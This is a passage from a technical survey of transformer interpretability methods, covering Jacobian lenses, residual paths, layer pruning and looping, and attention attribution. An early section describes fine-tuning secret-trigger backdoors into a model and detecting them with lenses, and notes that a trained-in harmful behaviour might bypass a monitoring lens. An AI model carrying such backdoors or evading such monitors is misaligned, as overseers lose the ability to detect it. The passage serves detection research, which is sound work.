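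The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, tries to reduce noise in a different way. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), it sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster and adds the eight matrices with learned weights, which can be negative. The weights are trained to make the lens show the intermediate step on tasks where that step is known. The method also changes the backward pass to reduce noise buildup in the normalizations and MLP layers. The lens still has only one matrix per layer, so it can't give the same direction opposite effects in different contexts.

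Petrowitsch and colleagues tested both lenses on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They fine-tuned backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, computed the change in its weights and used the lenses to turn the main directions of that change into lists of tokens. Compared with the logit lens, the J-lens improved the median rank of a word describing the backdoor in 10 of 12 settings. When they combined the layers, the J-lens rarely helped because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++-lens improved the combined rank in all 12 settings and placed such a word in the top ten in 11.

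Both lenses gave mixed results when applied to differences in activations instead of differences in weights. Calculating the scores also requires knowing the hidden behaviour in advance, so they compare methods but don't show that an auditor would have found the backdoor. For one backdoor, the lists contained refusal words that looked like a detection, but a comparison with models trained on the same prompts without a backdoor showed that those words weren't evidence of the backdoor.

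In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used averaged Jacobians to find directions for four kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity and conflicting evidence. For each kind, they subtracted the directions of words expressing certainty from those of words expressing doubt. They report that changing the stream along these directions can make a model hesitate even on simple questions. Their confidence score also beat established methods on reasoning benchmarks, but it combines the directions with the entropy of the model's predictions, so the lens alone doesn't account for the result.

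### Decodable information and used information

Information is decodable from a vector if some map can recover it, and the model uses that information if changing it would change what the model does. Suppose two coordinates always hold the same value but later layers read only the second. A trained map can rely on either one, while the derivative is 0 for the first and nonzero for the second. The J-lens therefore reflects what the model uses more closely than a trained map does, though only on average and for small changes.

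The distinction predates the lenses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers between 2016 and 2019 trained classifiers to find many kinds of linguistic information in neural networks. They caution that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information.

A lens can decode the same word in two tasks even if the word affects the model's output in only one. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different tasks on passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in every task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the model only had to continue the passage, the swap had no effect, and the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

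A model can also use information that the J-lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the line length instead, numbers appeared at many positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

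Unreadable output is therefore weak evidence that a vector contains nothing meaningful. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in 15 models that process images as well as text. The logit lens gave an interpretable description for only 24% of the vectors that represent parts of an image. Comparing the same vectors with those of words in ordinary sentences raised the share to 68%. The descriptions were rated by another AI model, whose ratings agreed substantially with those of human judges.

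Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of what a model uses the J-lens directions capture. They built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They then split each vector into a combination of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 two-step questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-lens directions at their original values.

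For this kind of question, the directions seem to account for most of the effect, but the line-breaking experiment shows that this doesn't hold for every task. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the J-lens is sufficient for monitoring a model, because a harmful behaviour that had become automatic in training might also bypass the directions the lens reads.

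## Short paths, gradual refinement and the use of depth

Residual networks (ResNets), which were used for image recognition, had skip connections before transformers did. These connections let information bypass a layer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, argued that a ResNet works more like a large collection of shallow networks than one deep network. If the same is true of transformers, researchers could explain much of a model's behaviour while ignoring most of its paths.

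### Counting the paths

A block is any part of a network that adds its output to its input. A path can go through each block or around it, so a network with n blocks has 2^n paths. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks (12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers), so it has 2^24 (about 16.8 million) paths. The number of paths through exactly k blocks is the binomial coefficient C(24, k), which is largest at k = 12. About 94% of the paths pass through 8 to 16 blocks, and fewer than 0.1% pass through 4 or fewer.

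Deleting one block removes half of all paths, and longer paths are more likely to be removed. In a network of 24 blocks, a path through k blocks has a k/24 chance of including the deleted one, so the deletion removes 17% of the paths through 4 blocks and 67% of those through 16.

### The experiments on image networks

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer network without skip connections. Deleting any single layer of the comparison network reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting most single blocks of the ResNet had no noticeable effect. The exceptions were the blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where a deletion lowered accuracy modestly.

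Deleting more blocks gradually increased the ResNet's error, as one would expect from an ensemble that loses members. The error rose from about 6% for the intact network to about 20% after ten deletions, and it rose steeply by the twentieth. Shuffling the blocks also increased the error smoothly.

The researchers then measured how much of the training gradient passes through paths of different lengths. They sent the gradient backwards through k randomly chosen blocks and around all the others, and found that its size shrank roughly exponentially with k. After multiplying the gradient size at each length by the number of paths of that length, they concluded that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. To check this, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10%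 with normal training, which is not a significant difference.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supports the same view. Its 14-layer network, with ten parallel functions in each block, had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, close to the 6.37% of a 110-layer ResNet with as many parameters. But the useful path length may not be fixed. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, found that the ensemble is mostly shallower than half the network's depth at first and deepens as training continues.

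### Why the paths are not terms of a sum

The output of two blocks is

```
y = x + f1(x) + f2( x + f1(x) )
```

If f2 were linear, the last term would split into f2(x) + f2(f1(x)), and each of the four paths would have its own term. For a nonlinear block, this usually fails. Take x = 1, f1(x) = 1 and f2(z) = max(0, z − 1):

```
f2( x + f1(x) )      = f2(2)         = 1
f2(x) + f2( f1(x) )  = f2(1) + f2(1) = 0
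```

The second block responds only to the combination of its two inputs, so its output can't be divided between the paths. The equations of Veit and colleagues also leave f2 unsplit. Their 2^n paths are routes through a diagram of the network, whereas the paths of an attention-only transformer with frozen attention patterns are exact terms of its output.

The gradient does split exactly. By the chain rule,

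```
dy/dx = (1 + f2')(1 + f1') = 1 + f1' + f2' + f2' f1'
```

with each slope taken at the values that occurred in the run. The gradient experiment therefore has a firmer basis than the talk of an ensemble. Its estimate still assumes that the gradients of different paths don't cancel, because it multiplies the size of a typical path's gradient by the number of paths.

### Gradual refinement

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explained the deletion results differently. In their account, the first block in a group makes a rough estimate of some features, and the later blocks improve it. Deleting a block gives the next one a slightly worse version of its usual input, so the network keeps working.

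The difference between a feature's value after some block and the value it is approaching should average zero. In a 50-layer ResNet run on 5,000 images, this held approximately in three of the four groups of blocks, while the blocks in the last group underestimated the features. The spread of the differences also shrank from block to block, but this is weaker evidence of gradual refinement because any running sum gets closer to its final value as fewer terms remain to be added.

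Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement through the loss. If a block with input h adds a small output F(h), the loss L becomes

```
L( h + F(h) ) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h
```

A block therefore lowers the loss when its output points against the gradient, as a step of gradient descent does. In four ResNet designs, the blocks' outputs pointed against it on average, most clearly in the later blocks. In two of the designs, the first few blocks changed their input far more, by up to twice its length, and deleting them could be catastrophic. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks build new features and later blocks refine them.

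### Telling the two readings apart

Deleting blocks isn't enough to show whether they act as an ensemble or gradually refine a value, since a mild loss of accuracy is consistent with both. Suppose three blocks add 4, 2 and 1 to a value that starts at 0 and should reach 8. In an ensemble, each block would add the same amount whatever the others did, while under refinement each would add half of the remaining gap.

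| | Ensemble | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
| Middle block deleted | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Last block repeated ten more times | 17 | just under 8 |

If blocks gradually refine a representation, later blocks should react when an earlier one is deleted, and repeating a block should help or at least do little harm. Self-repair in language models partly fits the first expectation.

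Jastrzębski and colleagues tested repetition by running the last block of a trained ResNet an extra 20 times, rescaling its output to keep the values from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, and the loss on the whole test set got worse.

They also trained networks whose later blocks shared the same weights. These did badly until each repetition had its own normalization settings. A 110-layer network with shared weights then had an error of 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for a 38-layer network with about as many parameters and 6.13% for an ordinary 110-layer network. Repeating one operation gave some of the benefit of depth, but less than using different operations at different depths.

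### Rank collapse in transformers

In a transformer, short paths also keep the vectors at different positions from becoming the same. Dong and colleagues proved that attention without skip connections or MLP layers drives these vectors together. Their proof relies on how attention scores depend on the differences between tokens.

Let r be the size of these differences between the vectors. Adding the same amount to all of a destination's scores doesn't change the softmax, so two destinations' attention patterns differ only because of a part of the scores that is proportional to r². Each destination then averages vectors that differ by about r, so the averages differ by about r² times r, or r³. If we ignore constant factors and start with r = 0.5, one layer reduces the differences to 0.125, a second to 0.002 and a third to less than 0.00000001. In the limit, the matrix of all the vectors has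 rank one.

With skip connections, one path bypasses every layer and carries the original differences between the tokens' vectors to the end. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three trained language models, the vectors quickly became almost identical.

They also isolated paths of different lengths in small transformers trained to memorize labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing. The models may still have used depth, because the short paths keep attention patterns that earlier layers helped to shape, as in path-order ablation.

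### Deleting and swapping transformer layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, repeated the deletion and reordering experiments on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They deleted one whole layer at a time, both attention and MLP, or swapped two neighbouring layers. The models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining, but deleting or moving the first layer made their predictions extremely uncertain. Swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

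In the middle of the models, swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one. A swap disturbs only the paths that go through both layers, while a deletion removes every path through the deleted layer. This suggests that neighbouring middle layers depend little on each other's output.

Lad and colleagues used these and other measurements to propose four stages of inference:

1. Detokenization: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
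2. Feature engineering: the model builds features from context, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the middle, many neurons promote particular next tokens. These neurons are most common about 85% of the way through.
4. Residual sharpening: in the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

To test the third stage, the researchers trained classifiers to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers using groups of neurons did better than those using single neurons, though extra inputs usually help a classifier. The researchers describe the stages as a hypothesis with fuzzy boundaries, based on averages that may hide how the model handles particular kinds of tokens.

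### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues measured how skipping one layer changes what later layers write. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half barely changed the later layers' outputs but affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier tokens had little effect on predictions at later tokens. The late layers thus seem to make small, mostly independent corrections to the next-token prediction. They resemble an ensemble because they depend little on each other, but they also refine the prediction. Most of these measurements used only ten mathematics problems.

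If a model solved problems step by step within one pass, it should rely more on late layers for problems with more steps. Csordás and colleagues saw no such shift, either for questions that link more facts or for harder mathematics problems. However, the small models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use deeper layers for later steps, at least in the four examples they inspected, so the transformer architecture doesn't rule out step-by-step computation across layers.

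Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They located the layer at which outputs stop opposing the residual stream and start reinforcing it. With one exception, this layer was 56 to 75% of the way through the model, both for completing everyday descriptions and for solving competition mathematics. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning were no different, so their better results probably come from the extra text they write. A second measure, based on the logit lens, was unstable, placing one model's transition at layer 20 on one task and at layer 1 on another.

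### Removing and repeating layers in 2026

Experiments that change the number of layers show more clearly that depth matters for some tasks. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) notes that models often still do well on classification benchmarks after losing whole layers. But pruning disrupts arithmetic and the tracking of parentheses, where a single wrong step can make the answer wrong.

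Repeating layers can help even without further training. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) re-applied a range of layers in ordinary pretrained models and reported modest but consistent gains. This supports the idea of gradual refinement, although the method needed interpolation to keep the repeated updates stable. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that the middle layers were usually the best to train for repetition.

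*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* compares two ways of repeating layers. The 2026 study used a 28-layer model trained to run layers 9 to 17 several times. Running the whole group four times instead of once raised accuracy on longer reasoning problems from 70.0% to 78.7%. Versions that repeated each layer in place before moving on to the next gained only 0.8 to 1.7 points, although in the versions measured, these repetitions moved the residual stream further than the whole-group loop did.

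Looping the whole group lets layer 9 read what layer 17 wrote, but repeating each layer in place does not. The gain therefore seems to come from longer chains of different operations. This is a problem for the simplest form of both interpretations, because neither independent shallow paths nor layers that each refine the same estimate would need such chains.

*SanSi* (2026) tested a looped model on puzzles that require an exact number of dependent steps. On one type of puzzle, the model was at least 75% accurate on up to 3 steps after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four, although its training puzzles had at most 8. An ordinary model with three times as many parameters met that threshold only up to 3 steps in its single pass.

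Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that, in many of the looped models they studied, each layer settled towards its own fixed point, a state that the next loop reproduces. The residual stream therefore followed the same cycle on every loop, and each loop went through stages of inference similar to those of an ordinary model. In these models, refinement happens from one loop to the next, while the layers within a loop do different things. The models were trained to loop, so they show what extra depth can do, but not how much of it an ordinary transformer uses.

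### When circuit analysis can ignore long paths

For next-token prediction on ordinary text, it is reasonable to start with short paths, because most middle layers can be removed individually with little effect on average, and late layers depend little on one another. But a layer with little average effect can still be essential for a few predictions, so Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect across prompts and tokens.

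Arithmetic, nested brackets and puzzles with many dependent steps are poor candidates for this shortcut, because removing layers hurts these tasks most or adding loops helps them most. Even a short path may need several links, such as the chain of about three heads in the circuit for indirect object identification. When a model writes out its reasoning, the computation also continues through the generated tokens, so the circuit for one token covers only part of the solution.

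MLP layers make it risky to discard paths one at a time. In the example with f2(z) = max(0, z − 1), removing either input reduces the block's output from 1 to 0, so the effects measured in two separate tests add up to 2, although the output is only 1. Backup paths can cause the opposite error, where separate tests understate the combined effect. A researcher who wants to ignore a set of long paths should therefore disable everything outside the proposed circuit at once and check that the model still performs the task.

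## Attention patterns: fixing them, tracing them and using them as explanations

In an attention-only transformer without layer normalization, softmax is the only nonlinear function. The other operations multiply vectors by fixed matrices, add vectors, or multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Removing the softmax would not make the model linear, because each head would still multiply queries by keys and attention weights by values, which all depend on the input. If a head used its raw scores as weights, doubling every input vector would multiply each score by 4 and each value by 2, which would multiply the head's output by 8.

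Freezing the attention patterns removes the nonlinearity from both the softmax and the products. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, first to record every head's pattern and then again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. Each weight A[i,j] is then a constant, so a head's output is a linear function of the residual vectors. Later heads apply linear maps to sums of these outputs, so the logits are linear in the tokens for any number of layers.

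### What a frozen pattern leaves out

The linear function matches the model exactly on the prompt that supplied the patterns, but not on other prompts. Suppose a head's scores for two source tokens are 2 and 0, and full attention to the first would raise some logit by 1, while the second has no effect. Now replace the first token with one that has a score of −1 and would raise the logit by 3:

| | Weight on first token | Change in logit |
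|---|---|---|
| Original token | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| New token, frozen pattern | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| New token, new pattern | 0.27 | 0.81 |

A frozen pattern explains what a head moved, but not why the head attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example where the reason is important. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another in a single run, used frozen patterns. For this prompt, the graph had a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the output. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

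Gradients through the softmax seem like an obvious way to find out. But the derivative of an attention weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 − A), which is almost zero when A is close to 1. The table shows this for one key that competes with four others, all with a score of 0. It compares the fall in attention that the gradient predicts with the actual fall when the winning score drops to 0:

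| Winning score | Weight | Gradient | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.990 | 0.0097 | 0.058 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.00018 | 0.0018 | 0.80 |

The more a key dominates the attention, the less credit the gradient gives it. Elhage and colleagues point out that this affects induction heads, whose keys contain information about the preceding token. When such a head puts nearly all its attention on one key, a gradient method gives that preceding token hardly any credit, although the head relied on it. Integrated gradients, which ACC++ uses, avoid the problem by averaging the slope over the whole change. Between scores of 0 and 10 the average slope is 0.08, and 10 times 0.08 gives the correct fall of 0.80.

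### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Before softmax, a score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query's residual vector and also in the key's. If a sparse autoencoder describes both vectors as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

```
x_i = Σ_q a_q d_q + b + e_i          x_j = Σ_k a_k d_k + b + e_j

x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_q Σ_k a_q a_k ( d_q^T W_QK d_k )  +  terms that contain b or e
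```

Here a is a feature's activation, d is its decoder vector, b is the autoencoder's bias and e is the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Friedman and colleagues score pairs of features by the factor in brackets. Kamath and colleagues also multiply by the activations and keep the terms with b and e, so the sum equals the head's actual score on the prompt. They call the terms QK attributions.

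A model has many heads, and most of them have nothing to do with a given prediction. The full method therefore first determines which heads matter:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, and draw a graph of how features in one layer influence features in the next.
2. For a connection from a source feature s to a target feature t at another position, compute each head's share, its "head loading":

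```
loading of head h = a_s a_t ( d_t^T W_OV^h d_s ) A^h[i,j]          t at position i, s at position j
```

3. For the heads with the largest loadings, list the pairs of query and key features by the size of their QK attributions.

The graph connects only adjacent layers because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with distance. But this restriction makes influence through MLP layers nonlinear, so those parts of the graph may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

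In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied "Sally" attended both to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this result, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

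A single attention score can contain several independent matches. If the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", the query's "Mary" feature matches the key's "token after Mary" feature, and the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the query and key match each other. The other two pairings of these features contribute little. If the two matches contributed 4 and 3 and the other pairings contributed nothing, the table of contributions would have rank 2, so no single pair of directions could reproduce it.

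Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks facts. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group did so when they didn't. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raised the first group's attention scores and lowered the second group's, and "red" did the reverse. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

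QK attributions explain attention scores, but the attention pattern also depends on how those scores compare with one another. A head may attend to one token because something lowered the scores of all the others. The attributions include the negative terms for those other tokens, but a researcher has to look for them by hand. The autoencoder's reconstruction error can also hide relevant information. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that the model attends to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature. They couldn't fully explain how that feature arises, because the inputs from other tokens were hidden in the reconstruction error.

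### Isolating one feature with contrastive covariances

QK attributions depend on the quality of the autoencoder. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't need one in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. The researcher chooses a property and collects many queries, each with a key that matches it in this property and a key that doesn't. Everything else about the two keys should be the same. The method then subtracts one average from another:

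```
ΔC = average of q k^T over matching keys  −  average of q k^T over non-matching keys
```

Suppose that queries and keys have two coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the first one records the property. Matching keys have the same first coordinate as the query and non-matching keys have the opposite one. The second coordinate agrees with the query's somewhat more often than not, for both kinds of key:

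```
matching        non-matching        difference
1  0            −1  0               2  0
0  0.5           0  0.5             0  0
```

The correlation in the second coordinate cancels, leaving only the chosen property. A singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions that encode the property in the queries and in the keys. The rank is the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the squared norm.

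Lee and colleagues first checked the method on small heads trained to match two known variables. It found the right number of dimensions for each variable as long as the two together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. In heads that were too narrow, the variables shared dimensions and the method gave the wrong count.

They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, where some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits or animals. Each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping two items' coordinates in this five-dimensional space, while leaving the rest of their keys unchanged, moved much of the attention from one item to the other. Some of it stayed, so these heads must also use features outside that space.

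A second experiment used prompts with nine objects in nine labelled boxes, followed by a question about where one object is. A head can find the right box by the object's position in the list or by the object's word. The position usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions and the word 9 or 10. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to a different box, and swapping both moved most of it.

The same directions show how much of a score the two properties explain. The query splits into a part for the place, a part for the word and a remainder, and each part's dot product with a key is its share of the score. In the example Lee and colleagues plot, some of the score remains unexplained, and individual parts raise the scores of wrong boxes, which is easy to miss after softmax. If the two sets of directions overlap, the shares depend on which set the researcher removes first.

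Singular-vector tracing finds directions in a head's weights without a property chosen in advance, whereas contrastive covariances can only test a property that the researcher already has in mind. The model may also divide information differently from how the researcher does. In the small heads with enough dimensions, training had split each variable further into its independent coordinates. Contrastive covariances can't reveal this split because they test for the variable as a whole.

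### One head on ordinary text

A head that answers multiple-choice questions on one prompt may do something else on most others. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool for studying heads across a broad sample of text. A user picks a head that scores unusually high on some measure, looks at the texts where it attends most strongly, and computes QK attributions for pairs of tokens in them. The tool also splits the head's output into pairs of features, one at the attended token and one at the destination.

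This worked without difficulty for one induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the end of "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream". The query contained a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contained one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head's output promoted another line break. The head therefore copies like an ordinary induction head but matches sounds instead of tokens.

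One early head has three unrelated functions. It connects line breaks, which helps the model keep track of line width, and it connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". It also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The queries, keys and outputs for the three functions formed separate clusters. The feature pairs suggested that the third function covered all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

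The multiple-choice head was harder to describe. None of the texts where it attended most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It generally seemed to attend to content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. The features for "relevant" in different settings were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head has one general function, but they are not fully convinced because they have no description precise enough to test against every example.

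The explanation of a fourth head was only partial. In sentences that list five cities and claim they are all in one country, though one is not, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city in 98% of 185 cases. For countries and their own cities, the mean cosine similarity was 0.17 in the residual stream but −0.47 between the head's queries and keys, so the head attends less to cities that match the country. On ordinary text, many of the head's examples didn't clearly fit this rule.

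### Functions spread over several heads

All these methods examine one head at a time, although a model might divide one function among several. Suppose head 1 attends equally to tokens a and b, and head 2 attends only to b. A later component that reads head 1's output with a weight of 2 and head 2's with a weight of −1 receives

```
2 × (0.5, 0.5) − (0, 1) = (1, 0)
```

This assumes that both heads pass on the same information. The component then receives only what is at a, and neither head's pattern shows this. Researchers call this attention superposition.

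Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked for it in *Progress on Attention* (2025). They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer, in which each feature moves information with its own weighted combination of the original heads' patterns. A second version, in which each feature could use only one head, usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

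They also compared layers 4 and 10 of the same 18-layer model, the layers with its clearest induction heads. An autoencoder trained on the value vectors of both layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. Some functions therefore seem to span several layers as well as several heads.

This evidence is indirect. A replacement layer with fewer options will usually do worse, and two layers that contain similar information can be described more compactly together even if each head works alone. Jermyn and colleagues present their results as preliminary. A year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected that some functions are spread over several heads but wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They also note that a head with several jobs isn't evidence of superposition, because a head, unlike a neuron, can write each job's result in a separate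 direction.

Jermyn and colleagues also tried pairing each query feature with exactly one key feature to describe how attention patterns form. When every feature was a single direction, they couldn't reproduce the patterns accurately with reasonably few active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reproduced patterns, however many others they added. These results may mean that attention requires features with several dimensions, though a problem with the training could also explain them.

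### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before these methods existed, researchers often explained a model's output by highlighting the words with the largest attention weights. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice on models that weren't transformers. Most used a recurrent network, which read the text word by word in both directions and produced a vector for each word, followed by a single attention layer, which averaged these vectors for a classifier.

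They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient (computed with the attention weights frozen) and the change in the output when they deleted the word. On film reviews, attention's rank correlation was 0.37 on average with the gradient and about 0.3 with deletion. On posts about baseball and hockey, both correlations were below 0.15. The gradient and deletion measures generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

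Next, they changed the attention weights of trained models and left everything else alone. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, they found weights that were close to the maximum possible difference. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. In a model that predicts whether patients have diabetes, however, changing the weights did affect positive diagnoses, probably because these depend on a few telling words.

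Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith took up the same question that year in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) wrote the best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights inserted for a single text are not ones the model would produce. The classifiers also reduce perhaps 179 word vectors to a single number, and many different weightings can produce the same number. If two words' vectors each support a score of 3, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.9. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

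"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first retrained the models with equal attention on every word. This hardly reduced performance on two news datasets, so those tasks can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions. The second trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies without deliberate changes. It varied a lot for negative diabetes cases, so the deliberately altered weights for those cases are less striking.

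For the third test, they trained one new model per dataset to imitate the original predictions with attention as different as possible. This worked on all four remaining datasets, though the attention weights couldn't differ as much as when Jain and Wallace altered each text separately. The fourth test gave attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights contain real information about which words matter, they should help this network too. The table shows its F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1:

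| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than those the simple network learned on its own, and the imitating model's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks, so attention in these models wasn't arbitrary.

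The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can offer a plausible account of a prediction, but they confirm the need for caution when looking for the one faithful account. Their fourth test shows that the weights carry information about the words, but it doesn't show that a particular prediction depended on the weights. Shuffling the weights is closer to an ablation, and for many texts it had little effect. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments, and that a later review found that the answer depends heavily on the task.

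When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews. They suspect the correlation was lower with the recurrent network because it mixes information from different words before attention is applied. If the vector at "waste" also contains information from the rest of the review, a large attention weight on it doesn't mean that the word itself mattered.

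### Weighting attention by the size of the values

Attention weights can mislead even when no earlier mixing has taken place, because they don't show how much there is to move. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5:

| | Attention weight | Length of value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
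| Second token | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The second token contributes more than five times as much, though the pattern suggests the opposite. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot value-weighted attention patterns, which show how large a vector the head moves from each position. They credit the approach to Kobayashi and colleagues (2020). *Order in the Court* (2021) lists it among several repairs that followed the criticism of raw attention weights. The survey also mentions an objection by Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should repair attention when other measures of a word's importance already exist.

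The length of W_OV x_j is a better measure than the length of the value vector, because it reflects what the head adds to the residual stream. Doubling all of a head's values and halving its output matrix doubles the length of the value vectors but doesn't change the model's output. A long W_OV x_j may still have no effect on the logits of interest, and two long vectors may cancel. Splitting a head's direct logit attribution by source token accounts for both problems, but covers only the head's direct effect.

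### Attention sinks

Raw and value-weighted patterns differ most at attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention although their content seems irrelevant. The sink is often the first token of the text. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing when it finds no match. Elhage and colleagues observe that heads sometimes use certain tokens as a resting position then, and that the value vectors of these tokens are small.

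Suppose the start token has a score of 8 and 100 other tokens each have a score of 0. The start token then gets 97% of the attention. If its value vector is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing. If one of the other tokens matches and its score rises to 14, that token gets 99.7%. The start token's score acts as a threshold that a match has to exceed. The induction heads in the two-layer models of 2021 use the start token this way.

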